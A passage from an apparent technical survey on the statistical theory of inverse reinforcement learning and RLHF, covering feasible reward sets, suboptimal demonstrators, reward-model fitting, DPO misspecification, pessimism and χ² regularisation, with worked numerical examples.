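| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate 1 | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
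| Candidate 2 | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Candidate 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The score correctly separates candidate 1 from candidate 3. But candidate 2 scores as well as candidate 1, even though a system that optimised candidate 2 would serve the soup. Lazzati and colleagues accept this limit, since someone who only eats muffins gives no evidence about how they compare cake with soup.

Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, checks one reward at a time to see whether C(r) is below a chosen threshold. It estimates J(π_E; r) from demonstrations and J*(r) from its own exploration. In a linear MDP, the amount of data needed for either estimate does not grow with the number of states. If the estimates are accurate to within ε and the threshold is ε, the algorithm accepts every reward in the feasible set and no reward with C(r) above 2ε.

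When exploration would be dangerous, the learner must learn from a fixed dataset. Lazzati and colleagues give a sample bound for this case, but it covers only small, finite state spaces. The bound grows as 1/d_min, where d_min is the probability of the rarest relevant state-action pair in the data. If that pair appears once in 10,000 samples, this factor alone is 10,000.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes

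Imperfect demonstrators can reveal things that a perfect one would not. Suppose a second person always eats the cake, and the learner knows that this person loses at most 0.05 compared with the best choice. Then the cake is at most 0.05 worse than the muffin, which rules out candidate 2. The soup's value remains unknown, because neither person eats it.

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, develop this idea for one optimal demonstrator and several others with known limits on their losses. The imperfect demonstrators help most when they behave differently from the optimal one but do nearly as well. If the second person ate cake only 1% of the time, the limit on cake's shortfall would be 0.05/0.01 = 5, which is useless when rewards can differ by at most 2. Rare actions also raise the number of samples needed. Poiani and colleagues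 prove a lower bound that grows as 1/π_min, where π_min measures how rarely the imperfect demonstrators take some of their actions. They also show that adding imperfect demonstrators never reduces the number of samples needed, although it does reduce the ambiguity.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not require an optimal demonstrator. They keep every reward that respects the declared limit for each demonstrator, and bound how much an optimal policy could lose under the worst remaining reward. One bound uses weighted mixtures of the demonstrators. If the visit frequencies of some mixture differ from the optimal ones by 0.1 in total, and its average declared limit is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.12.

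The 0.12 bound is weaker than it looks because Kim and colleagues scale rewards to sum to 1 over all states and actions. With 100 state–action pairs, the average reward is 0.01, and the loss cannot exceed 0.12 unless some pair has a reward above 0.12. The bound therefore adds no information when rewards are spread over many pairs. Another of their bounds needs no near-optimal mixture, but it requires demonstrators varied enough that every badly wrong reward would violate at least one demonstrator's limit. A developer could not check this without already knowing a good deal about the true reward. Both bounds assume the visit frequencies are known exactly, so they describe the remaining ambiguity but not the number of demonstrations needed.

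Kim and colleagues also construct cases where the error of their set becomes arbitrarily small while the error of maximum-entropy and ranking methods stays constant. Their experiments on grid worlds and language-model fine-tuning agree with the theory.

The declared limits have no obvious source. Poiani and colleagues give the example of racing drivers, from amateurs to professionals. Lap times would show how much the drivers differ in skill, but if lap time is the right measure, most of the objective is already known. If a limit is too strict, it excludes the true reward, and more demonstrations from the same people won't correct this.

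### Faster rates from random behaviour

The learner's error can shrink faster if the demonstrator maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) assume a reward that is linear in known features, a known environment and bonus weight, and enough variation in behaviour to identify the feature weights. They prove that after n demonstrations, both the KL divergence between the demonstrator's and learner's trajectory distributions and the squared error in the feature weights shrink like 1/n. Earlier results, including Syed and Schapire's from 2007, gave rates of 1/√n for a related measure of loss. With a hundred times as much data, 1/n falls by a factor of 100, while 1/√n falls by a factor of 10.

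The improvement in reward earned can be smaller. In a deterministic environment that satisfies all the assumptions, the KL divergence with d features and n demonstrations averages about d/(2n) once n is large, or 0.005 for 10 features and 1,000 demonstrations. Pinsker's inequality bounds differences in probability by the square root of half the KL divergence, so no event is then more than 0.05 more likely under one policy than under the other. If returns span 10 units, the learner's expected return is within 0.5 of the demonstrator's. Halving this bound takes four times as many demonstrations, just as it would at a rate of 1/√n.

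If no reward in the class explains the behaviour exactly, the KL divergence stops falling once the learner has found the best approximation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, in the deterministic case, no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate. When transitions are random, it remains open whether any method for this problem is both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

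Without known features, learning can require far more data. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that action values vary smoothly over a D-dimensional state space. Among the rewards that fit the behaviour, they choose the one with the smallest average square. This choice is a convention, so the chosen reward may differ from the true one. For functions of smoothness β (roughly, the number of derivatives), they prove that the squared error after N observations is of order N^(−2β/(D+2β)), up to logarithms, with a matching lower bound. With β = 2, cutting the squared error by a factor of ten takes about 32 times as much data in two dimensions and a million times as much in 20. The error is also averaged over the demonstrator's behaviour, so it gives little weight to situations that the demonstrator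 avoids.

### A certified set or a certified policy

| Work | Assumed link between reward and behaviour | What the bound certifies | Data needed, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | None, but the reward is linear in k known features | A policy within ε of the demonstrator | H² log(k/δ)/ε² demonstrations |
| Metelli and colleagues | The demonstrator is optimal | The feasible reward set, to within ε | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² queries |
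| Lazzati and colleagues, linear MDPs | The demonstrator is optimal | C(r) for every candidate reward, to within ε | H³d log(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations and H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes of exploration |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | The demonstrator maximises a linear reward plus an entropy bonus | Trajectories like the demonstrator's, and the reward weights | d/ε demonstrations for a KL divergence of ε, in the deterministic case |

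A developer with a certified set of rewards still has to choose one to train a system on, and the certificate doesn't cover that choice. The set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere. Metelli and colleagues leave open how their guarantee relates to the single reward an algorithm picks.

If the developer cautiously judges each policy by how it compares with the demonstrator under the worst reward in the feasible set, no policy does better than copying the demonstrator. Every reward in the set makes the demonstrator optimal, so no policy can beat the demonstrator under any of them, and a copy does equally well under all of them. Copying doesn't require the set, but the set becomes useful when copying is impossible, as in a new environment, or when other evidence can rule out some of its rewards. A single comparison between the cake and the soup, answered correctly, would have eliminated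 candidate 2.

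## Fitting a reward model to human comparisons

RLHF fits one reward model to many comparisons like the one between the cake and the soup. It uses maximum likelihood, choosing the reward that makes the recorded answers most probable.

### From answers to an estimate

Zhu and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of d known features, r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), and the learner has to find the weights θ. For a language model, the features are usually the outputs of its last hidden layer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives d as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

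For each comparison i, the learner subtracts the loser's features from the winner's to get a vector x_i. Under Bradley–Terry, the recorded answer then has probability σ(θ · x_i). The estimate θ̂ is the θ that minimises the logistic loss

ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) · sum over i of log σ(θ · x_i)

Each comparison pushes θ in the direction x_i with strength 1 − σ(θ · x_i), the probability that the current model gives to the opposite answer. The push is therefore strong when the model gives the observed answer a low probability, and it approaches zero as that probability approaches 1. At the minimum of the loss, the pushes sum to zero.

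Suppose people compare two responses 100 times and pick the first response in 80 of those comparisons. The loss is lowest where σ of the reward difference equals 0.8, so the estimated difference is log 4, or 1.39, with a standard error of 0.25. If people had picked the first response all 100 times, the loss would keep falling as the difference grew, and no finite estimate would minimise it. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by assuming a known upper bound B on the length of θ.

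### How fast the estimate converges

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√( (1/n) · sum over i of ((θ̂ − θ*) · x_i)² ) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) )

where θ* holds the true weights and C is a constant that they do not specify. The left side is the typical error in the predicted reward difference, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. If every compared pair was equally polite, the weight on politeness never enters the loss, and an error in that weight adds nothing to the left side however large it is. The theorem then gives no information about responses that differ in politeness, which is one reason why a policy that maximises a well-fitted reward can still be bad.

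The proof bounds how far sampling noise can move the minimum of the loss from the true weights. At the true weights, the gradient of the loss is zero apart from sampling noise of order √(d/n). The loss curves upward with strength at least γ along the directions in which the compared items differ, which limits how far the noise can move the minimum in those directions. Dividing the noise by the curvature gives the bound.

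The constant γ is

γ = 1 / (2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB))

where L is the largest length of a feature vector. This is the slope of σ at a reward difference of LB. When rewards are far apart, σ is nearly flat. People pick the better option 99.3% of the time at a difference of 5 and 99.8% at a difference of 6, so their answers say little about which of the two is right. Raising LB from 1 to 5 reduces γ from 0.197 to 0.0066. Because the required number of comparisons grows as 1/γ², it increases by a factor of about 870.

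Even that is too optimistic for the theorem as proved. The lemma is stated with LB, but the proof uses the slope at 2LB, because rewards between −LB and LB can differ by as much as 2LB. With 2LB, the factor is about 5.3 million.

The actual difficulty grows much more slowly than the bound. For a single pair, estimating the reward difference with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 510 comparisons when the true difference is 1 and about 15,000 when it is 5, a factor of 30. The bound is looser because its proof accounts for the flat slope but not for the lower noise in nearly certain answers.

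For models of realistic size, the bound is weak. With 4,096 features, LB = 1, δ = 0.05, and 33,000 comparisons, one for each prompt in InstructGPT's reward data, the guaranteed error is 1.8 if C = 1 and we use the more favourable γ. No two rewards can differ by more than 2. InstructGPT had several comparisons per prompt, which lowers the bound somewhat. But the theorem is mainly useful for showing how the guaranteed error scales with data, halving each time the data quadruples.

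Zhu and colleagues' bound also assumes fixed features, whereas developers usually train the whole network. They extend it to rewards that are not linear in the weights, but the extended bound includes a term that depends on the curvature of the reward function and does not shrink with more data. They leave open how to remove this term, but they show that the true weights still minimise the expected loss, so the difficulty is in the rate of convergence and in finding the minimum.

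### Rankings of several responses

To model how people rank K responses, Zhu and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person first chooses a favorite, picking each response with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, and then chooses among the rest in the same way until all are ranked. If three responses have rewards log 4, log 2 and 0, the person ranks them in that order with probability 4/7 × 2/3, or about 38%.

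A developer can maximise the probability of whole rankings, or split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fit a Bradley–Terry model to them, as the InstructGPT team did. Both methods converge to the true weights. Splitting treats the pairs as independent evidence, although the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses are far from independent. Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting whole rankings is more efficient with large samples, and in their simulations its advantage was bigger for nine responses than for four. Their finite-sample error bound is worse for whole rankings by a factor of K², but they think this comes from a loose proof.

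### When no reward in the class is right

All of these results assume realizability, meaning that the true reward lies in the class being fitted. If it doesn't, more data lead the learner to the wrong reward that minimises the KL divergence between people's actual answer probabilities and the predicted ones, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two good responses and a bad one. Let the good ones each have a true reward of 1 and the bad one 0. The bad response's features lie exactly halfway between those of the good ones, so a linear reward model must give it the average of the rewards it assigns to them. If all pairs are equally common, the best-fitting model gives all three responses the same reward. Raising one good response above the bad one would push the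 other below it by the same amount, and people prefer each good response to the bad one equally strongly.

Reinforcement learning on a constant reward leaves the policy unchanged. If the reference policy gives the bad response a third of the time, the trained policy does too, even with unlimited data. The best policy at β = 0.1 would give it 0.002% of the time. A developer could catch this particular failure by checking the reward model's predictions on new comparisons, because people reject the bad response 73% of the time and the reward model predicts 50%.

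### Fitting the policy directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor. It is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when people compare two of them. Any policy therefore has an implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), and DPO fits the policy by putting that implicit reward into the logistic loss. In the earlier example, where people prefer one response 80% of the time, the policy must raise the odds of the winner against the loser by a factor of 4 when β = 1, and by 4¹⁰, about a million, when β = 0.1.

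These factors multiply the reference policy's odds, so the preferred response may still end up less likely. If its reward is higher by 1 and β = 0.5, its odds improve by a factor of 7.4. If the reference policy favoured the worse response by 10 to 1, the trained policy would still favour it by 1.35 to 1. This reversal is better understood as a drawback of the KL penalty, which DPO and RLHF share. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only when the reversal doesn't occur. But the algebra above holds whichever response ends up more likely, and Shi and colleagues prove that both methods reach the same policy whenever the reward and policy classes are rich enough.

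The equivalence fails when the policy class is too small. DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to responses, but a real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards that the policy class can express, weighting the projection by how often each pair was compared. DPO finds the right policy if the true reward is in that set, but otherwise the policy it finds depends on which pairs the developer collected.

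Their smallest example has one prompt, three responses and one parameter:

| Response | True reward | Policy probability proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | e^θ |
| B | 3 | e^(−θ) |
| C | 1 | 1 |

The base policy has θ = 0 and gives each response a third of the time. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, so raising A above C necessarily lowers B below C. People prefer A to C 73% of the time. If nearly all the data compare A with C, DPO matches that frequency by setting βθ = 1, and the best response becomes the least likely one. With β = 1, the example works out as follows:

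| Method and data | θ | Probability of B | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.43 | 48% | 2.17 |
| DPO, A–C pairs ten times as common as each other pair | 0.40 | 21% | 1.90 |
| DPO, almost only A–C pairs | 1.00 | 9% | 1.85 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 66% | 2.42 |

DPO lowers the policy's average reward once A–C pairs outnumber each of the other pairs by more than about 3.65 to 1. This happens even though the data are unlimited, every answer follows Bradley–Terry, and the base policy covers all three responses well, so none of the usual explanations applies. RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot make this mistake, because keeping the base policy incurs no KL penalty, and RLHF changes it only if the average reward rises by enough to offset the penalty.

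Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response so that the sum can match people's answers even when the policy alone can't. Unrestricted offsets would fit all the data by themselves and leave the policy with nothing to learn, so AuxDPO allows only offsets that would not change the first small step of RLHF away from the base policy. In the example, A and B must therefore have the same offset. The true rewards 2, 3 and 1 then split into implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 plus offsets of 2.5, 2.5 and 1. This is the only split that works, whatever the mix of pairs, provided the comparisons connect all three responses.

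With β = 1, AuxDPO reaches an average reward of 2.20, compared with RLHF's 2.42. It falls short because the restriction on offsets is exact only for small steps, and the gap closes as β grows. For large models, AuxDPO has to enforce the restriction approximately, one batch of data at a time. In tests on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, it beat DPO in all 12 settings. In one setting, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on general preference data and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. DPO raised its accuracy from 25% to 27%, and AuxDPO raised it to 39%. These gains fit the theory, but they don't show how much of DPO's shortfall came from misspecification.

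### Which method wins

Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and measure success by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the best policy | Both find it | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy class does not | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

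The example with two good responses and a bad one shows that each method can clearly beat the other. When only the reward model is restricted, RLHF stays at the reference policy and DPO finds the best policy. When only the policy is restricted, so that raising one good response's odds against the bad one lowers the other good response's odds, DPO fits a constant reward and keeps giving the bad response a third of the time. RLHF learns the true reward, concentrates on one of the good responses, and with β = 0.1 gives the bad one less than 0.01% of the time. Fresh comparisons drawn from the current policy don't help DPO in this case. When the reward and policy classes are both wrong but can express the same rewards, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well, and DPO with fresh comparisons can beat both.

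It is hard to say which case describes a given language model. Reward models are often smaller than the policies they train (InstructGPT's had 6 billion parameters, against 175 billion for its largest policy), which makes a wrong reward class more likely. But the policy's task is harder, because a reward model scores a finished response, while the policy's probabilities for the first word must already reflect how good each possible continuation would be. Shi and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2 Large, using an existing reward model as the true reward. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they weakened the reward model instead.

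Learning the policy directly can also require more data. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses, in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, and its squared error shrinks like k log d / n, where n is the number of comparisons. DPO has to learn the first token's reward mixed with the value of what may follow, which can depend on all d features, and no DPO estimator can do better than order d/n. If 10 of 4,096 features matter, the ratio of DPO's error rate to the reward model's is about 49, ignoring constants. Shi and colleagues cite measurements in which 4.2% to 7.5% of features were enough for an effective reward model. At those levels, again with 4,096 features, the ratio is only 1.6 to 2.9.

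Even this gap depends on a reward-fitting method that searches over subsets of features, which is impractical when there are thousands. Shi and colleagues prove an error bound of order √(k log d / n) for a practical alternative. Their lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least of order d², and in that range √(k log d / n) is larger than d/n, so these bounds do not establish an advantage for the practical method. There is no gap in a one-step linear model where the policy and the reward share the same weights. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, however, a separate reward model built on GPT-2 Large predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, and its lead grew as the number of comparisons fell.

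## Why an accurate reward model can still produce a bad policy

The error bounds in the last section limit the reward model's average error over the responses that people compared. Optimising a policy shifts it towards responses that the reward model overrates, as the three-response example in the first section showed, and these may be rare in the data. This shift can ruin a policy even when the reward model predicts almost every comparison as well as possible.

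### One misleading answer

Zhu and colleagues prove this with a single state, four actions and a reward that is linear in known features, so every assumption behind the likelihood bound holds. Two features matter, with true weights −1 and 0.1. (A third feature is zero for every action, and its weight only makes the weights sum to zero.) The dataset contains n − 1 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ and just one of a₂ with a₃. For n = 10,000, a typical result when that one comparison goes the wrong way is:

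| Action | Features | True reward | Learned reward | Lowest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1, 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.4 |
| a₂ | 1, 0 | −1 | 1.36 | −1.5 |
| a₃ | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

Under Bradley–Terry, the person picks a₂ over the better a₃ with probability σ(−1), or 27%. When this happens, that answer is the only evidence about the first weight, so maximum likelihood sets that weight to the largest value the assumed limit allows. A greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest learned reward, then picks a₁ and loses 0.1 − (−0.9) = 1.

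More data don't help, because the additional comparisons are all between a₁ and a₂. Zhu and colleagues state that the greedy policy's expected regret is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. One step of their proof needs n above 500, but the conclusion also holds for smaller datasets. For large n, the expected regret is about 0.27. The reward model would still look excellent in testing, because on new comparisons in the same proportions it would be badly wrong about only one pair in 10,000.

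The example is extreme because the dataset compares a₂ with a₃ only once, however large it grows. If 1% of the comparisons were between these two, the greedy policy would soon pick the better one. But a language model can give so many different responses that any dataset leaves some of them almost untested.

### Scoring policies by their worst plausible value

Pessimism is the standard remedy. The learner first builds a confidence set, which contains all weights θ whose predictions on the compared pairs are close to those of the fitted weights. The likelihood bound supplies the radius ε of this set, measured as a root-mean-square difference in predicted reward, so that the true weights belong to the set with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner then gives each policy the lowest value that any member of the set assigns to it:

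Ĵ(π) = min over θ in the set of E[ θ · (φ(s, π(s)) − v) ]

Finally, it chooses the policy with the highest score. The vector v holds the features of a reference response, which the method needs because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

In the example, with rewards measured relative to a₃, the comparisons of a₁ with a₂ determine the second weight with a standard error of about 0.02, so the reward of a₄ is still 0.06 at two standard errors below the estimate. The single comparison of a₂ with a₃ hardly limits the first weight, so the reward of a₁ could be as low as −1.4. The pessimistic learner therefore picks a₄, the best action. With fewer than about 1,600 comparisons, the lowest plausible reward of a₄ would typically fall below zero and the learner would pick a₃ instead, for a regret of only 0.1. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's regret in this example is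 at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n.

The three-term identity for regret from the first section shows why this works. Let Ĵ now be the pessimistic score, measured from the same reference as J. The middle bracket is still at most zero. The last bracket, Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂), is the amount by which the learner overrates its own choice. It is also at most zero if the true weights are in the confidence set, because the lowest value in the set cannot exceed the true one. In that case, regret is at most the first bracket, J(π*) − Ĵ(π*), which is the amount by which the pessimistic score underestimates the best policy.

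That amount depends on how well the data cover the best policy. Let u be the best policy's average feature vector minus v, and let x₁, …, x_n be the feature differences of the compared pairs. Define

Λ = max over θ of |θ · u| / √( (1/n) · sum over i of (θ · x_i)² )

Λ is the largest factor by which an error in the weights can matter more for the best policy than for a typical pair in the data. The regret is at most 2εΛ. Since ε shrinks like √(d/n), Zhu and colleagues' upper bound is of order Λ√(d/n) when rewards stay within a fixed range. They also prove that, once n is large enough, every method's worst-case regret is at least a constant times Λ√(d/n). Doubling Λ therefore quadruples the number of comparisons needed to guarantee the same regret.

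In the four-action example, Λ is about 1 for a₄, although no comparison involves a₄. The learner infers a₄'s reward from the difference between a₁ and a₂, which is valid only because the reward is exactly linear. For a₁, Λ is about √n, which cancels the benefit of more data.

Zhu and colleagues' guarantee also holds with any other policy in place of π*. Even if the data cover the best policy poorly, the pessimistic learner still performs at least nearly as well as every policy the data cover well.

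### Why a KL penalty is too weak

Explicit confidence sets are impractical for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in InstructGPT's training serves a similar purpose, because it keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this penalty is too weak for the job. They measure coverage by

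C(π) = E[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ], with y drawn from π

where π₀ is the reference policy that produced the compared responses. The coefficient is 1 when the two policies agree. Suppose the reference policy gives some response with probability 0.01 and the target policy always gives it. Then C(π) = 100, but the KL divergence is only ln 100, or about 4.6. If the reference probability falls to 0.0001, C(π) rises to 10,000 and the KL divergence only doubles, to 9.2.

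The coverage coefficient is the better guide to how wrong the reward model can be. If the reward model's root-mean-square error in reward differences is ε under the reference policy, its average error under π is at most √C(π) · ε. For ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.5 in the first case and 5 in the second. The limit is this large because an error of 0.5 on a response that makes up 1% of the data adds only 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.05² to the mean squared error. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty only doubles between the two cases, from 0.46 to 0.92, while the limit on the error grows tenfold.

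Huang and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty of β · C(π), which equals the χ² divergence up to scaling and a constant. After this penalty, the learner can overrate a policy by at most √C(π) · ε − β · C(π), which never exceeds ε²/(4β), whichever policy it chooses. The best policy also pays the penalty, so the regret is at most

√C(π*) · ε + β · C(π*) + ε²/(4β)

Choosing β = ε/(2√C(π*)) makes the total 2√C(π*) · ε. For ε = 0.05, the total is 0.14 if C(π*) = 2 and 1 if C(π*) = 100.

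A bound of this kind needs only single-policy coverage, because it depends on the coefficient of the policy the learner has to match. Greedy methods and DPO generally need all-policy coverage, meaning their bounds depend on the largest coefficient of any candidate policy. If one candidate always gives a response that the reference policy gives one time in a million, the all-policy coefficient is at least a million, even if C(π*) is 2. This difference suggests that overoptimisation comes partly from the algorithm and not only from missing data.

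Huang and colleagues build the χ² penalty into DPO by changing one line. Where DPO uses log(π/π₀), their method, χPO, uses π/π₀ + log(π/π₀), and it also clips extreme values. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under the new penalty can make a response at most 11 times as likely as the reference policy does, compared with about 22,000 times under the KL penalty alone. If the policy class contains this best policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret of χPO is at most a constant times

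V · e^(2R) · √( C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n )

where rewards lie between 0 and R, V limits the policies' implicit reward differences, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The factor e^(2R), like γ in the likelihood bound, reflects how little nearly certain answers reveal. It is 7.4 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5. The bound also requires a β that suits C(π*), which nobody knows in advance. Without that knowledge, √C(π*) becomes C(π*).

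This example shows how DPO and χPO differ. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half of the time, and each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n). One of the rare responses is worth 1, but the learner doesn't know which. The other rare response and all remaining responses are worth 0. With n = 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both possible rewards then fit the data equally well. If the learner picks the wrong one and β = 0.05, DPO gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time and χPO gives it 0.5% of the time. Raising β to about 0.15 would reduce DPO's loss relative to the safe response to 0.03, but Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which no β works. Adding an imitation term to DPO, which other researchers have proposed as a form of pessimism, also fails in that case.

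Huang and colleagues then trained a model with one billion parameters to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset, and had GPT-4o judge its summaries against a baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
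| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual setting, β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference is within the noise. But χPO tolerates long training and a badly chosen β much better, partly because the same β restrains it more strongly. χPO also got worse after four passes at β = 0.05.

Single-policy coverage is not enough if preferences don't come from a reward, for example because people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The natural goal is then a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues construct two cases in which the data cover such a policy with a coverage coefficient of at most 2. Yet for any learner and any amount of data, in at least one of the cases another policy beats the learned one at least 53% of the time on average. To know that no other policy beats a given one more than half the time, the learner also needs evidence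 about the alternatives.

### Comparing whole trajectories

When a task has many steps, people usually compare whole trajectories, and coverage of individual steps may not be enough. Suppose a system chooses left or right at each of two steps, the state never changes, and the data contain only the trajectories left–left and right–right. Each action makes up half of the data at each step. People are indifferent between the two trajectories. Two reward functions fit this preference: one gives 1 for going left first and 1 for going right second, and the other gives 1 for going right first and 1 for going left second. The policy left–right earns 2 under the first and 0 under the second. Any policy the learner chooses earns at least 1 less than the best policy under one of them, and the learner cannot tell them apart with more data of the same kind.

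*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves that this problem is general. For any per-step coverage coefficient C above 1 and any task with at least two steps, there are cases where expected regret stays above a constant times min(C − 1, 1), however large the dataset. The paper's pessimistic method instead requires the data to cover whole trajectories. In the worst case, its bound depends on the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data. This ratio can be exponentially larger than the per-step coefficient. If the data come from 20 coin flips and the target policy always chooses heads, the per-step coefficient is 2 and the trajectory ratio is 2²⁰, about a million.

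Restricting the reward class can make the requirement much milder, as linearity did for a₄. Zhan and colleagues also show that if the learner uses the data-collecting policy as its reference, the learned policy is, with high probability, at least as good as that policy. But their method searches for the worst reward in a confidence set, which is computationally hard in general.

*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) removes the computational obstacle by setting up a game between a policy and an adversary. The policy tries to increase its modeled reward relative to the data-collecting policy, while the adversary adjusts the reward model to reduce that advantage. A penalty applies when the adversary's reward differences depart from the fitted ones, so the method needs no explicit confidence set. It performed about as well as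 the best existing methods on continuous control tasks, but its guarantee still requires trajectory coverage.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, relax that requirement. They assume that both trajectories in every pair come independently from one policy whose choices depend only on the current state. In the left–right example, such a policy would also produce left–right and right–left, and comparisons with these would reveal the true reward. Errors at different steps can then no longer cancel in every trajectory. Ren and Xie prove a regret bound of order

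H² · √( C / n )

up to logarithmic factors and constants that describe the comparisons, where C is the per-step coefficient and H is the number of steps. For the 20 coin flips, C is 2 instead of a million. Besides realizability, the theorem assumes that the class of value functions is rich enough to represent the updates that the algorithm makes. The constants for the comparisons may also be large in long tasks, where returns can differ so much that the answers are nearly certain.

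These results are compatible with Zhan and colleagues' lower bound, despite the apparent contradiction, because that bound also covers data in which choices at different steps are correlated. A developer who controls data collection can choose a suitable policy for it, but one who inherits a dataset may not know how it was collected.

Learning from trajectory-level feedback can take more data even under good conditions. Ren and Xie prove that when whole H-step trajectories receive numerical scores, reaching regret ε can take on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, compared with a known lower bound of H³/ε² when the learner sees a reward at every step. The problem becomes much harder if a trajectory counts as a success only when every step succeeds. A failure then doesn't reveal which step went wrong, and the number of trajectories needed can grow like 2^H, even with a per-step coefficient of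 at most 2. In Ren and Xie's construction, getting expected regret below 1/8 takes at least 262,000 trajectories for 20 steps and 275 billion for 40.

### Updating the reward model during training

Pessimism keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable. Another approach is to refit the reward model as the policy moves. Developers can collect fresh comparisons for this, but Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old ones. They multiply each comparison's loss by

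π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x) / ( π₀(y₁|x) · π₀(y₂|x) )

where π is the current policy and y₁ and y₂ are the two responses. If the current policy makes both responses ten times as likely, the comparison counts 100 times as much.

The correction matters most when no reward in the class is right, because the reward that best fits the reference policy's responses can then fit the current policy's responses poorly, even with unlimited data. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted fit approaches the best available approximation for the current policy as the dataset grows. Their error bound is proportional to the largest weight, W, so if W rises from 1 to 100, achieving the same bound takes about 10,000 times as many comparisons.

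Weights can be much larger for long responses. If the current policy makes each token 5% more likely, a pair of 200-token responses gets a weight of about 300 million. Shrinking the weights makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias. Refitting the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues do it only occasionally. In their experiments on summarisation and chatbot tasks, the method beat both standard RLHF and DPO. They don't prove that the policy converges to the best one. Weighting also can't supply information about responses that nobody compared.

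### When deployment brings different prompts

The probability of the prompt x cancels out of the weights above because Ackermann and colleagues assume that prompts come from the same distribution throughout. Zhu and colleagues make the same assumption, as do Huang and colleagues, and both average regret over that distribution. These theorems therefore do not cover a change in what users ask after deployment, which is a different shift from the one that optimisation causes.

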